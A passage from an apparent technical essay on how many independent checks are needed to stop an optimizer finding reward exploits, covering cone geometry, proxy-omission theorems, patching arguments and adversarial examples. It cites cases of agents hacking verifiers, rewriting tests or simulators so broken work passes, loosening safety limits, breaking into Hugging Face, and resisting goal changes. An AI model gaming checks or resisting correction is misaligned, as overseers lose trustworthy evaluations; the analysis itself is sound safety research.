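Ten checks reject all but about one direction in a thousand, but at least one direction is certain to pass. With twenty checks, there is an even chance that no direction passes, and with forty, an exploit is very unlikely to exist.

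The higher the dimension, the rarer passing directions can be without being absent. In 1,000 dimensions, 1,000 random half-spaces together accept about one direction in 10³⁰¹, too few for a random search to find. But an optimizer can easily calculate one, because each check's score is a weighted sum of the 1,000 coordinates. It picks a positive score for every check and solves 1,000 equations in 1,000 unknowns. This approach fails when there are more checks than dimensions, but linear programming, a standard method for systems of linear inequalities, still finds a passing direction if one exists.

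The chance that any direction passes every check drops sharply when the number of checks is about twice the dimension. In 1,000 dimensions, it falls from 99% with 1,900 checks to 1.5% with 2,100. *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019), a textbook, shows that as random half-spaces are added one by one, the largest number that still share a direction is on average exactly twice the dimension.

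The textbook covers how many random labels a linear classifier with d adjustable weights can memorize. The same mathematics applies here, with the optimizer's candidate in place of the weights and each check in place of a labelled example. A linear classifier can memorize about two random labels per weight, so an optimizer can pass about two random checks per degree of freedom.

### Measuring how much a check removes

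Many checks accept much less than half of all directions. To cover them, suppose that each check accepts a convex cone, which is a set of directions that also contains every mixture of the directions in it. Amelunxen, Lotz and colleagues (2013), in *Living on the Edge*, introduced a way to measure the size of a cone as if it were a flat subspace. They call it the statistical dimension, δ. To compute it, draw a random vector g with d independent standard normal entries, find the nearest point of the cone, and square that point's distance from the tip. The average over many draws is

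δ(C) = E‖Π_C(g)‖²

where Π_C(g) is the point of the cone C nearest to g.

Some cases are easy to work out:

- In a flat subspace of j dimensions, the nearest point keeps j independent components of g. Each averages 1 when squared, so δ = j.
- In a half-space, g is already inside half of the time and keeps all d components. Otherwise the nearest point is on the boundary, which has d − 1 dimensions. The average is δ = d − 1/2.
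- The set of all vectors with no negative entries, called an orthant, has δ = d/2.
- A round cone containing every direction within an angle α of its axis has δ close to d·sin²α.

Amelunxen and colleagues proved that two cones in d dimensions, one of them rotated at random, almost certainly share a direction if their statistical dimensions add up to well over d, and almost certainly don't if the sum is well under d. The width of the uncertain range is proportional to √d. In 10,000 dimensions, the theorem guarantees at least 99% certainty once the sum is about 700 above or below 10,000.

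In d dimensions, the statistical dimensions of two orthants add up to exactly d. Cosson and Massoulié (2026), in *The value of random zero-sum games*, point out that two randomly rotated orthants share a direction with probability 1/2, whatever the dimension. They show that the orthants meet exactly when one player of a certain random game can avoid losing on average, which by symmetry has probability 1/2. In 100 dimensions, two randomly rotated orthants therefore overlap half the time, even though each contains only about one in 10³⁰ of all directions and they share, on average, only about one in 10⁶⁰.

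McCoy and Tropp (2013), in *The achievable performance of convex demixing*, extended the theorem to any number of randomly rotated cones and a flat subspace. Their subject was separating mixed signals, but the same formula can describe checks. The subspace represents an optimizer with m degrees of freedom in a space of d dimensions, and each of the n cones is what one check accepts. If every cone has statistical dimension δ, the checks almost certainly block the optimizer when

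n(d − δ) > m

by a clear margin. When the left side is clearly smaller, some direction almost certainly passes.

The quantity d − δ is the number of dimensions that one check removes. Amelunxen and colleagues interpret it similarly for signal recovery, where prior knowledge about the signal acts like d − δ extra equations. A check that fixes the exact value of a weighted sum removes one dimension. A half-space removes half a dimension, because it constrains a random change only half the time. Blocking m degrees of freedom therefore takes more than 2m half-spaces, which agrees with Wendel's theorem.

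For half-spaces, the number of checks needed doesn't depend on the size of the whole space. Blocking an optimizer with 100 degrees of freedom takes about 200 such checks, whether they read 1,000 numbers or the 150,528 values of a large image. Developers can therefore estimate how many checks they need by counting what the optimizer can vary.

The formula overestimates how many checks are needed. For an optimizer with 1,000 degrees of freedom, it guarantees that the chance of an exploit is below 1% at about 2,300 half-space checks, whereas Wendel's sum, which is exact, reaches 1% at about 2,110. But the formula also covers cones for which an exact count is impractical.

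It also shows that a check's acceptance rate can be a misleading measure of its strength. In 100 dimensions, a round cone with an angle of 60° accepts about one random direction in 20 million and removes about 25 dimensions. A set of 24 random half-spaces accepts about one direction in 17 million but removes only 12 dimensions. The two are about equally hard to pass by random sampling, but the cone removes about twice as many of the dimensions available to a stronger optimizer. Four such cones remove about as many dimensions as 200 half-spaces. This supports the idea, discussed with Salvatore and colleagues' measurements, that one narrow check can replace many broad ones.

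### Two exchange rates

The number of checks a developer needs thus depends on how the optimizer searches:

- Against an optimizer that only samples, the number of checks grows with log K. At p = 0.1, one more check offsets ten times as many tries.
- Against an optimizer that can solve for a passing candidate, the number of checks must exceed m/(d − δ). If each check removes the same number of dimensions as before, doubling the degrees of freedom doubles the number of checks.

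The two rates can differ greatly. Forty half-space checks reduce the expected number of exploits in a random search of a trillion candidates to about one, even if the optimizer has a million degrees of freedom. Stopping an optimizer that solves for a passing candidate takes about 200 such checks if it has 100 degrees of freedom, and about two million if it has a million.

Neither rate is hopeless for the developer, since neither requires exponentially many checks. The linear rate is still demanding, because each further check has to remove as much as the earlier ones did. Training and other guided searches fall somewhere between blind sampling and exact solution.

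A strong search may also leave evidence behind, in the form of checks that its solution only just passes. *High-dimensional optimization under nonconvex excluded volume constraints* (Sclocchi and Urbani, 2022) studies an optimizer that minimizes a simple function while satisfying many random constraints. The analysis uses the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous. When there are few constraints, the number that the best solution only just satisfies is smaller than the number of degrees of freedom. As constraints are added, the problem reaches a transition where the two numbers become equal. Sclocchi and Urbani conjecture that they stay equal until no solution is left.

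If checks behave like these constraints, an exploit that took a lot of optimization to find would pass unusually many checks by a very small margin. Developers could look for this pattern by recording scores as well as accept-or-reject decisions. Nobody appears to have established that this pattern distinguishes exploits from good candidates, which an optimizer may also push close to several limits.

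### What the model assumes

The theorems about half-spaces and cones are sound, but applying them to reward models, classifiers and unit tests is an analogy. No theorem shows that trained checks behave like random cones. The analogy depends on several assumptions:

- Random orientation: the direction in which each cone points is unrelated to the others.
- Independence: a bad candidate that passes one check is no more likely to pass the next.
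- Convexity: a check that accepts two changes also accepts any mixture of them.
- No tolerance: the boundary of each check passes exactly through the starting point, so that even a slight drop in the score leads to rejection.
- Fixed dimension: the number of ways in which a candidate can be good or bad stays the same as the optimizer improves.

Random orientation is probably the least realistic assumption for learned checks. As Kabluchko and Tarasov state it, Wendel's theorem requires only that coincidences, such as two identical boundaries, are ruled out and that replacing any of the checks with their opposites leaves the probabilities unchanged. The checks can otherwise depend on one another. But a developer who wants true answers is more likely to pick a check that rewards them than its opposite, which rewards false ones.

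Every useful check must accept good candidates, so the checks' cones all include the good directions, no matter how many checks there are. The model fits better if it covers only changes that don't affect true quality. For those changes, there is no good reason for a check to favor one direction over its opposite, and any bias it has is an accident of its design or training.

Even those accidents may not be random, because reward models trained on the same ratings can share them. The models' cones then overlap more than randomly placed cones would. McCoy and Tropp report a similar problem with signals. The formula predicts the results well when the signals have very different structures but seems too optimistic when the structures are more alike.

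Independence is the next weakest assumption, and the product rule depends on it completely. The linear rate may be less sensitive to some kinds of correlation. *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024) notes that a linear classifier can memorize more examples when they are correlated, but that the number still grows in proportion to its number of inputs. By the same exchange of roles as before, correlated checks would be easier to pass, so more of them would be needed per degree of freedom, but the total would still be proportional to the degrees of freedom.

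The set of inputs that a learned check accepts is also unlikely to be convex, but this can help either side. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea of removed dimensions to sets of any shape. Its measure is the number of dimensions a random flat slice of the space must have before it is certain to hit the set. In three dimensions, a random line is certain to hit an infinite plane, so the number for the plane is one. The surface of a ball is also two-dimensional, but a random line or plane can miss it, so its number is three.

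An accepted region of limited size can thus be harder to reach than its dimension suggests, which helps the developer. Araya and colleagues also prove that a set made of several pieces is at least as easy to hit as its easiest piece. So if a check is strict almost everywhere but has one large gap, passing it is at least as easy as hitting that gap.

Tolerance also weakens the guarantee. Most checks accept candidates that score a little worse than the starting point, as long as they stay above a pass mark. Removing every shared direction then only keeps exploits within some distance of the start. For example, the 200 flat checks around a ball in 100 dimensions formed a box with no direction leading out, but its corners were ten units from the centre.

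Montanari, Zhong and Zhou (2021), in *Tractability from overparametrization*, analysed a random version of this problem. They looked for a vector of length 1 that satisfies many random linear constraints, each to within a fixed shortfall. Solutions exist up to some threshold ratio of constraints to dimensions, but the linear-programming method they studied finds them only up to a lower ratio.

For checks, the gap between the thresholds would be a range in which exploits exist but this method doesn't find them. That is weaker safety than having no exploits, since a better algorithm could find them. Montanari and colleagues leave open how other algorithms would perform.

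### Counting dimensions in trained classifiers

Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) tried the same kind of count on real networks in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, which gives some idea of how far the analogy holds. They started from a CIFAR-10 photograph and adjusted it to raise the network's confidence in a different class, allowing changes only within a random flat subspace. They repeated this with subspaces of different dimensions to find the dimension at which the confidence typically reached 50%. That dimension estimates how many dimensions the network removes.

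For a network with over 90% accuracy on ordinary photographs, the estimate for every class was below 72 of the 3,072 dimensions. A check can therefore classify most ordinary photographs correctly and still remove less than 3% of the dimensions available to an attacker.

Fort and colleagues also averaged the predictions of several independently trained networks. For small groups, the number of dimensions removed grew roughly in proportion to the number of networks, as the cone model predicts for randomly oriented sets. Two-dimensional slices through the image space also showed the networks' accepted regions lying at seemingly unrelated angles. This is direct evidence that separately trained classifiers can compound as the optimistic argument requires.

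It does not show that enough networks would stop an attacker. The proportional growth fit well only for small groups, and even if it continued, blocking an attacker who controls all 3,072 values would take at least 43 networks. Averaging predictions is also different from requiring every network to accept. Finally, networks that seem unrelated in random subspaces can still share the weaknesses that let adversarial examples transfer.

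Individual networks that were more accurate, or more robust to noise and other common distortions, accepted regions of higher dimension and so removed fewer dimensions. Combining networks was the only method tested that improved accuracy while shrinking the accepted regions. Salvatore and colleagues, however, found that networks more robust to attacks accepted fewer dimensions. The two studies measured dimension differently and examined different kinds of robustness, so they don't strictly conflict. But a developer can't assume that a more accurate check leaves an optimizer fewer options.

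The count also depends on where the search begins. Fort and colleagues' measure depends on how wide the accepted region looks from the starting image, and a region looks wider from nearby. *How many degrees of freedom do we need to train deep networks* (2021) applies the same geometry to training restricted to a random subspace of a network's weights. It suggests that some ordinary training first brings the network closer to good solutions, so a lower-dimensional subspace is enough to reach them. A model that has already trained against similar checks might likewise need fewer degrees of freedom to reach an exploit than one starting from scratch.

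## The case that new options appear faster than checks

The estimates of how many checks it takes to block an optimizer assume that the number of ways a candidate can go wrong is fixed. Pessimists argue that a more capable optimizer gains options that the designers of the existing checks didn't anticipate, and that developers can't add new checks quickly enough to cover them. The simplest version of this argument is an informal one about patching bad behaviour, and several papers prove related results.

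### The nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, described the patching problem in Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*. (Arbital was a website of explanatory articles.) In his example, programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy. It starts by telling jokes and helping people take out their rubbish. As the programmers make it more capable, it finds stronger methods, and they ban each one:

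1. The AI plans to give people heroin, so the programmers subtract 100 points from its score if it does.
2. It plans to give them cocaine instead. The programmers penalize every drug on the official list of prohibited drugs.
3. It plans to invent a drug that isn't on the list. The programmers penalize forcing any psychoactive drug on people.
4. It plans to build a separate machine to administer heroin, and then to pay people to do it. The programmers extend the penalty to machines and people.
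5. It plans an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily. The programmers penalize that too.

The AI goes back to the rubbish, and the problem seems to be solved. It then becomes capable enough to resist further changes to its goal, and discovers that it can alter people's brains to produce extreme levels of natural opiates.

An AI that maximizes a score chooses the highest-scoring option available. A penalty lowers the score of that option and of anything else it covers, but it doesn't change whatever made the option score well. If heroin scores 95 points for happiness, cocaine 94 and jokes 10, a 100-point penalty on heroin moves cocaine into first place. The AI's next choice therefore tends to be the most similar option that the penalty doesn't cover. If no such option is available yet, the penalty appears to work until a more capable AI finds one.

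The Arbital article gives three conditions for the pattern to recur. The AI must search for anything that achieves its goal, so that a variant of a banned plan works as well as the original. The range of options must be too complicated for anyone to list all the variants. And the AI must lack an exact definition of what people want. Tic-tac-toe fails the second condition because a programmer can consider every square. Chess is too large for that, but a chess program has an exact definition of a win, so nobody has to patch its goal.

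In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko designed fleets for a naval wargame. It used warships as fuel tenders so that damaged ships at the front could swap places with fresh ones at the rear. The organizers changed the rules to make swapping slower, but Lenat thought the changes opened more loopholes than they closed. In one new design, a damaged ship sank itself so that it wouldn't make the fleet less agile.

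The argument describes a pattern but doesn't establish a rate. In Yudkowsky's story the bans get broader, from one drug to every forced use of a psychoactive drug, so a later ban may remove far more options than an earlier one. The last round is disastrous largely because the programmers can no longer respond. He concludes that an AI should choose from a list of approved kinds of action, because a list of banned ones will always have gaps. In effect, this replaces many broad checks with one narrow check that rejects anything unfamiliar, including good new ideas.

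### Replies to the patching argument

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in the comments on the Arbital article. He found the concern sensible but took it as a reason to avoid systems that maximize a score minus a list of penalties. Such a system "looks totally doomed", he wrote, so he didn't expect reasonable developers to rely on one. He thought developers who can't define what they want should build a system that doesn't maximize anything explicitly defined.

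Yudkowsky suggested that his real disagreement with Christiano was about whether advanced AI would search a wide range of options for the best one. Christiano's alternative was an agent guided by its overseer's approval. Yudkowsky expected even this design to involve such a search once someone worked out the details.

Much current training resembles the design that Christiano dismissed, including the run in which a style check stopped an agent from hacking the Gaia2 verifier. One well-aimed patch was enough for that agent and the options it had, but the same patch might not hold for a more capable agent.

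Developers could also treat patches as examples of a general rule. Suppose a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, then a blue one, and developers ban breaking each in turn. Instead of adding more colours to the list, they can train the robot to infer what the bans have in common, and hope that enough varied examples will teach it restrictions that nobody wrote down. Zhao and colleagues had modest success with this approach when they retrained a judge on labelled examples to reject empty responses.

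The same examples can fit several rules. If a person rewards a robot by pressing a button, "get the person to press the button" fits the examples as well as "do what the person wants", and it may be the simpler rule. The Arbital article also gives reasons to doubt that a set of labelled examples could cover everything people care about. To a person, "poisonous" is a single idea, but the molecules it describes form a very irregular set. Language models have learned many irregular categories from text, so this objection is weaker than it may once have seemed. But a model can, like an image classifier, apply a category correctly in ordinary cases and still fail when an optimizer searches for exceptions.

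### Proxies that omit something

A proxy that covers only part of what people care about can do harm even if the optimizer never finds a surprising trick. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by L attributes, all of which matter to the person the AI works for. More of any attribute is better, but limited resources force trade-offs. The AI maximizes a fixed proxy that depends on only J of the L attributes.

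The paper's first theorem is that if the AI settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value. The proof is that if an omitted attribute were any higher, the AI could lower it, spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy, and get a better score.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of these four amounts. Because attention is limited, the squares of the amounts can't add up to more than 100.

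Suppose revenue and engagement each start at 1 and the other two attributes each start at 7, for a total of 16, and none can fall below zero. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. As the system shifts resources evenly towards those two, total value rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5, and then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement are each about 7.07 and the other two are zero. Anyone who watched only the rise would conclude that the proxy worked.

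In this example, the final total rises as the proxy covers more attributes, from 10 with one attribute to 14.1 with two, 17.3 with three and 20 with all four. A proxy that omits one attribute still leaves the designers better off than at the start, because the omitted attribute can't fall below zero.

The second theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell covers attributes that can fall much further. Its main condition is that, for any level of value u, the set of achievable states worth at least u is compact. Loosely, going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either unachievable or worth less than u. This typically happens when each attribute yields diminishing returns on the resources put into it. The theorem shows that the condition holds exactly when every fixed proxy with an omission is dangerous, meaning that fully optimizing the proxy drives total value to or below any given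 level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

Under this theorem, checking 99 attributes out of 100 gives no guarantee if the last one can fall without limit. But the theorem also assumes that nobody ever changes the proxy, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that relaxing their assumptions helps a great deal. If the AI must leave every omitted attribute unchanged, any gain on a suitable proxy is a real gain. If the designers can also keep updating the proxy, a proxy that covers only two attributes at a time is enough to reach the best possible state, under standard assumptions about the shape of the trade-offs.

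The proxy can therefore include very few attributes even as L grows. The other requirement then becomes the difficult one, because the AI would need a way to protect things that nobody had listed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to be hard to do reliably.

### Proxies that differ at all

Skalse and colleagues set a stricter test for an unhackable proxy: no change may raise the proxy and lower the true reward, however slightly. They illustrate it with a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at one point.

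A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable. Cleaning the attic alone scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 1, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 and is worth 2. Some omissions are harmless, though. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable, because no combination of rooms scores higher than another on this proxy while being worth less.

That exception disappears if the robot can randomize. Cleaning the kitchen every time and the attic nine times in ten scores 0.9 on the proxy and has a true value of 1.9. Switching to cleaning only the attic, every time, raises the proxy score to 1 but lowers the true value to 1.

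Skalse and colleagues prove that if the optimizer chooses from a finite set of policies, at least two of which behave differently, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. They also prove that no such proxy exists if the set includes every small variation on some policy. Restricting the optimizer to near-optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help, because both sets still include such variations. A language model gives each possible response an adjustable probability, so the second result describes it better.

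Expected reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each situation. In the space of those frequencies, the directions that raise the proxy fill one half-space, and the directions that lower the true reward fill another. Unless these half-spaces are exact opposites, they overlap, and any direction in the overlap raises the proxy while lowering the true reward.

The same reasoning extends to several checks, each of which accepts a change only if its own score rises. If all the scores can rise together, some accepted change lowers the true reward unless the true reward is a weighted sum of the scores with no negative weights. This follows from Farkas's lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities. A single check is enough if it points in exactly the same direction as the true reward. If the checks point in directions unrelated to the true reward, ruling out such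 changes takes at least as many checks as there are dimensions, which fits the linear rate for random half-spaces.

However, hackable means only that a harmful change exists. That change could be tiny, or so hard to find that no training run ever reaches it. The definition is also symmetric, so it counts cases that nobody worries about. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to come across a way to solve climate change, but that option still counts because it would be much better by the true standard and worse by the proxy. The theorem therefore shows that the exploitable region is almost never empty, but it gives no information about the region's size or how fast it grows.

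### More tools and more to check

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, do make a claim about growth. They argue that developers fall behind as AI agents gain tools, such as web browsers and databases. They start from five assumptions, which they call axioms:

- The quality of the agent's work has several dimensions, N in total.
- The evaluation covers only K of them, where K is less than N.
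- The agent responds to the evaluation.
- The agent has a limited amount of effort to divide among the dimensions.
- With T tools, N is at least T + αT(T−1)/2, where α is the fraction of tool pairs that interact.

The last axiom reflects that an agent can misuse each tool on its own and can also misuse two tools together, for example by running them in the wrong order.

The other four axioms, together with a model of how the agent divides its effort, lead to the equilibrium in the paper's title. The agent acts as if it gave each dimension a weight of

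- λr + (1 − λ)w if the evaluation covers it, and
- (1 − λ)w if it doesn't.

Here w is the dimension's true importance, r is the reward for it, and λ is the share of the agent's motivation that comes from the evaluation. Effort on any dimension has diminishing returns, so the agent spreads its effort until one more unit would be worth the same on every dimension, according to its own weights. Uncovered dimensions have the lowest weights relative to their true importance, so they get at most the ideal amount of effort and usually less.

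For example, suppose two dimensions are equally important but the evaluation covers only one. Let r and w both be 1, let λ be one half, and let quality in each dimension be the square root of the effort spent on it. The agent then gives the covered dimension a weight of 1 and the other a weight of 0.5, so it puts 80% of its effort into the first and 20% into the second. Total quality is about 5% lower than with an even split, which would be best.

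New options can appear faster than checks because connecting one more tool takes a roughly fixed amount of work, while testing it together with every existing tool takes work in proportion to the number of tools, T. Full coverage therefore needs total testing work to grow as fast as T². If it grows more slowly, the covered share K/N falls towards zero. Suppose that every pair of tools interacts (α = 1) and developers add five checks per tool, each covering one dimension. These checks can cover every dimension with up to nine tools, but only 50 of 55 with ten tools and 500 of 5,050 with a hundred.

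Falling coverage alone doesn't imply Wang and Huang's conclusion that reward hacking becomes more severe without bound. The table extends the worked example to many equally important dimensions. In one version, the reward for each covered dimension stays fixed as tools are added. In the other, the total reward grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, so each covered dimension earns more as coverage falls.

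| Tools | Dimensions covered | Coverage | Quality lost, same reward per covered dimension | Quality lost, reward concentrated on covered dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 45 of 45 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 50 of 55 | 91% | 1% | 1% |
| 29 | 145 of 435 | 33% | 6% | 18% |
| 100 | 500 of 5,050 | 10% | 4% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 5,000 of 500,500 | 1% | 0.5% | 80% |

With the same reward per dimension, the loss peaks at about 6% and then shrinks, because an evaluation that covers almost nothing hardly affects the agent, whose remaining motivation is assumed to match the true importance of each dimension. With concentrated reward, the agent puts nearly all its effort into a few covered dimensions, and the pessimistic conclusion holds. The severity therefore depends both on how many dimensions the evaluation misses and on how hard training pushes on the ones it covers. Wang and Huang's equilibrium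 result proves only that incomplete coverage causes some loss, although they cite it as proof that distortion always grows as coverage falls.

The tool axiom also assumes more than it seems to. Wang and Huang defend it by arguing that combining tools would be pointless if they never interacted. This rules out α = 0, but not an α that falls as tools are added. If each tool interacts with only six others, a hundred tools have 300 interacting pairs instead of 4,950. That makes 400 dimensions in total, which 500 checks could cover. But some failures may require three tools, and a hundred tools form 161,700 groups of three. How fast N grows depends on real agents, so an axiom can't settle it.

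The dimensions also may not matter equally. If a tenth of them accounted for 90% of the value, 500 well-chosen checks would cover most of what mattered, even with a hundred tools. Effort on a covered dimension can also improve an uncovered one, such as when more careful reasoning makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent. Wang and Huang accept this but argue that it reduces the distortion without removing it.

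A single score can respond to any number of dimensions, so one general check could cover many of them. Wang and Huang say that a reward model that outputs a single score covers only one dimension, however complex the model is. But their own model of the agent adds the rewards for all K covered dimensions into a single total. If that total gave every dimension its true weight, maximizing it would produce the ideal division of effort. Getting the weights right is hard, and a single score reveals less about which dimensions went wrong, but neither problem requires a separate check for every pair of tools. The cone model suggests the same, since one narrow check there can remove as many dimensions as dozens of half-spaces.

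The largest gap is that this model covers neglect but not reward exploits. In the model, the worst an agent can do to an uncovered dimension is to put no effort into it. This describes a coding agent that neglects readability, but not one that rewrites the tests so that broken code passes, because nothing in the equations rewards an agent for making a dimension actively bad. Wang and Huang discuss this more dangerous case separately. They conjecture that above some level of capability, an agent gains more by making its work harder to evaluate than by doing it better, but they say they haven't proved this.

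They also suggest giving the same model larger and larger sets of tools and measuring quality on dimensions that the evaluation leaves out. This experiment would test the claim about growth directly. To test the danger as well, researchers would need to count exploits separately from ordinary neglect.

### How much developers would have to specify

An optimizer can try as many candidates as its computing budget allows and learn from the score of each one. Developers can use the same computing power to train a reward model, but their information about the true standard comes from people, who can label only a limited number of cases. More computing power therefore helps the optimizer explore without giving developers any new information about what people want.

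Good behaviour is stable under training only if no available change earns a higher score, and this becomes less likely as the number of dimensions grows. Suppose there are 1,000 independent kinds of change, and each has a 99% chance of lowering the score. By the product rule, the chance that all of them lower it is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. Developers have to block every route to a higher score because the optimizer needs only one. This estimate is too pessimistic if one check blocks many routes at once, as a half-space does.

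Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, turn the information argument into a theorem. They accept that developers can usually patch a failure once they find it, and that most known reward hacking has been harmless, but they worry that there are too many possible failures to exclude in advance. In their example, a coding agent manages an electricity grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulated tests. Protective shutdowns cause most of the outages, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass.

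They compare two kinds of ignorance. An agent that acts at random achieves little but does little damage. A very capable agent that maximizes a score unrelated to the true reward rearranges the world for no good purpose, which they expect to be much worse. Their safety threshold V lies between the average results of these two agents. The theorem gives the least information about the true reward that a proxy must contain if a very capable agent that maximizes it is to reach the threshold:

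information ≥ (1/p) × D(V ‖ b)

Here b is slightly above the average result of maximizing an unrelated score. D measures, in bits, the difference between a coin that lands heads with probability V and one that lands heads with probability b. Each outcome has some chance of being achievable by a capable agent, averaged over the environments the agent might face, and p is the highest of these chances. When p is small, any safe outcome the developers describe will probably be unattainable, so they have to describe many.

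With V = 0.5 and b = 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which is smaller than many photo files. Marklund and colleagues expect a prohibitive amount because they suppose that describing one safe outcome could take terabytes, and that developers might need millions or billions of descriptions. For the formula to give an amount that large, b would have to be almost unimaginably small, because halving b adds only about half a bit to D. The theorem shows how the requirement depends on V, b and p, but the conclusion that no developer could meet it depends on estimates of those numbers.

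The main theorem also makes the strong assumption that the value of one outcome carries no information about the value of any other, so an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about the next. A second theorem puts outcomes into groups and assumes the agent can generalize perfectly within a group but not at all between groups.

Marklund and colleagues argue that this barely reduces the requirement, but their argument is for a special case in which either all the outcomes in a group are attainable or none are. A broad group such as "the grid keeps running normally" should be much easier to reach than any single sequence of events within it. If a capable agent can nearly always reach some such group, p is close to 1 and the bound falls to a few bits. The dispute is then about how well a reward model generalizes, as it was for the vases.

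Marklund and colleagues' other main result, which is more encouraging, is that for any amount of information, however small, some proxy containing that much can improve on random behaviour if the optimization is weak enough. This needs only the mild condition that some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others. Developers already limit optimization by keeping a trained model close to its starting point or by stopping training early. Marklund and colleagues also suggest that developers keep updating the reward as they watch the agent, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's interactive solution.

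Some failures happen even when it is already clear what an AI system shouldn't do. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody needed a more detailed account of human values to know this was unacceptable, but no check stopped the agents in time. Developers can make progress on such failures by applying what they already know, even if they can never specify everything that matters.

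### Agents that don't aim for a high score

A more radical response is to avoid building agents whose goal is a high score from a grader, meaning any check that rates plans. Such an agent has a reason to look for the grader's mistakes, because an overrated plan serves its goal as well as one that deserves the same score. The more plans it considers, the larger the mistake it can expect to find. If all the plans are equally good and the grader's errors follow a normal distribution, the top-rated plan's score will be too high by an average of about 3.2 standard deviations with a thousand plans and about 4.9 with a million.

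This objection applies even to simple goals, because a grader for "make diamonds" has exploitable errors just as a grader for "act morally" does. A clearer goal therefore doesn't remove the conflict between an agent and the check it is trying to satisfy. On this view, adding graders doesn't remove that conflict either. An agent that cared about diamonds themselves would have no reason to look for a plan that merely fooled a diamond-counter, and would avoid such a plan if it noticed one.

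Under this proposal, developers could still use scores in training, but they would have to avoid producing an agent that pursues the score when it makes decisions. Nobody yet has a reliable way to avoid this. Training reinforces whatever scores well, including any exploits the agent stumbles on, so developers would still need checks good enough to keep exploits from shaping the agent's motives. Those checks would only have to work on behaviour that occurs in training, which is a much smaller set than every plan a capable agent could think of.

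Even a partly successful version could leave the patching problem in place. The essay *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* proposes that an AI's motives need only produce safe behaviour in the dangerous situations the AI actually meets. It acknowledges that an AI that follows rules but also has some long-term goals might still look for the nearest unblocked strategy, in this case a harmful plan that its rules allow.

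## Whether a search can reach exploits that occupy almost no volume

Enough independent checks can make exploits extremely rare, though they almost never remove every one. How much protection that rarity gives depends on how the optimizer searches. An optimizer that draws candidates at random needs about a trillion tries to find an exploit that occupies a trillionth of the space. But if it has feedback on which changes bring a candidate closer to acceptance, it may find a tiny exploitable region almost as quickly as a large one.

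### Sampling and guided search

A lock with 20 dials of ten digits has 10²⁰ combinations. If the lock gives no feedback until it opens, a person guessing at random needs about 10²⁰ tries. If it also shows how many dials are right, the person can turn one dial at a time, keep each change that raises the count, and open the lock in fewer than 200 tries, even though the right combination is just as rare.

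A check that returns a score guides an optimizer in the same way. An optimizer with access to a neural network's internals can compute the gradient, the slope of the score with respect to every input value at once. In reinforcement learning, a model writes some responses, training makes the high-scoring ones more probable, and the changed model writes the next batch. A check that only accepts or rejects gives less guidance, because training can't reinforce an exploit until the model has produced it by chance.

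This difference determines whether the number of checks must grow with the logarithm of the optimizer's tries or in proportion to its degrees of freedom.

### Random noise and worst-case perturbations

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, compared the shortest perturbation that changes a classifier's label with the random noise needed to do the same. If the boundary between two labels is nearly flat, the noise must be about √d times as long, where d is the number of input values. This is because a random vector of length L typically moves the image only about L/√d in the direction of the shortest path to the boundary, and the rest of the movement is parallel to the boundary.

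A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values, so the factor is about 55. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) found that perturbations with an average ℓ2 length of 0.214 fooled an undefended CIFAR-10 network. Spread evenly, a perturbation of that length changes each value by about one of the 255 steps in an image file. Random noise would need a length of about 11.9, or 55 steps per value, to cross a flat boundary about one time in six, and anyone would notice noise that large.

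Suppose an attacker can use perturbations twice as long as the shortest one that causes an error. With a flat boundary in 3,072 dimensions, fewer than one direction in 10¹⁹³ leads to an error at that length. A random search could not find such a direction, but a guided search can, because the gradient points along the shortest path to the boundary. A tiny exploitable volume therefore does not protect an image classifier against a guided search, and the number of checks has to grow with the attacker's degrees of freedom.

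*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) reports that networks trained on noisy images still misclassified many noisy versions of most test images. Making those errors rarer would do little to move them farther from the test images, as with the errors in the two-spheres experiment.

An attacker who controls only some of an image's dimensions can fool a network with a smaller perturbation than random noise needs. Fawzi and colleagues showed that an attacker who controls m of the d dimensions needs a perturbation about √(d/m) times as long as one who controls them all, a rule Godfrey and colleagues later found for ℓ2 budgets. In the CIFAR-10 example, an attacker who controls 31 random directions could fool the network with a perturbation of about 2.1, compared with 11.9 for pure noise. In tests on four networks, the average length was within 10% of the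 prediction, even when the attacker controlled only 1% of the dimensions. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) derives the √d factor for other kinds of random noise and confirms the predictions on deep networks.

### Combined defences in 2017

He et al. tested three combinations of weak defences to see whether any made a strong one. The first compared a network's output for an image with its outputs for simplified copies of that image. The second combined networks that specialized in different groups of classes with a general network. The third combined three detectors that other researchers had proposed separately.

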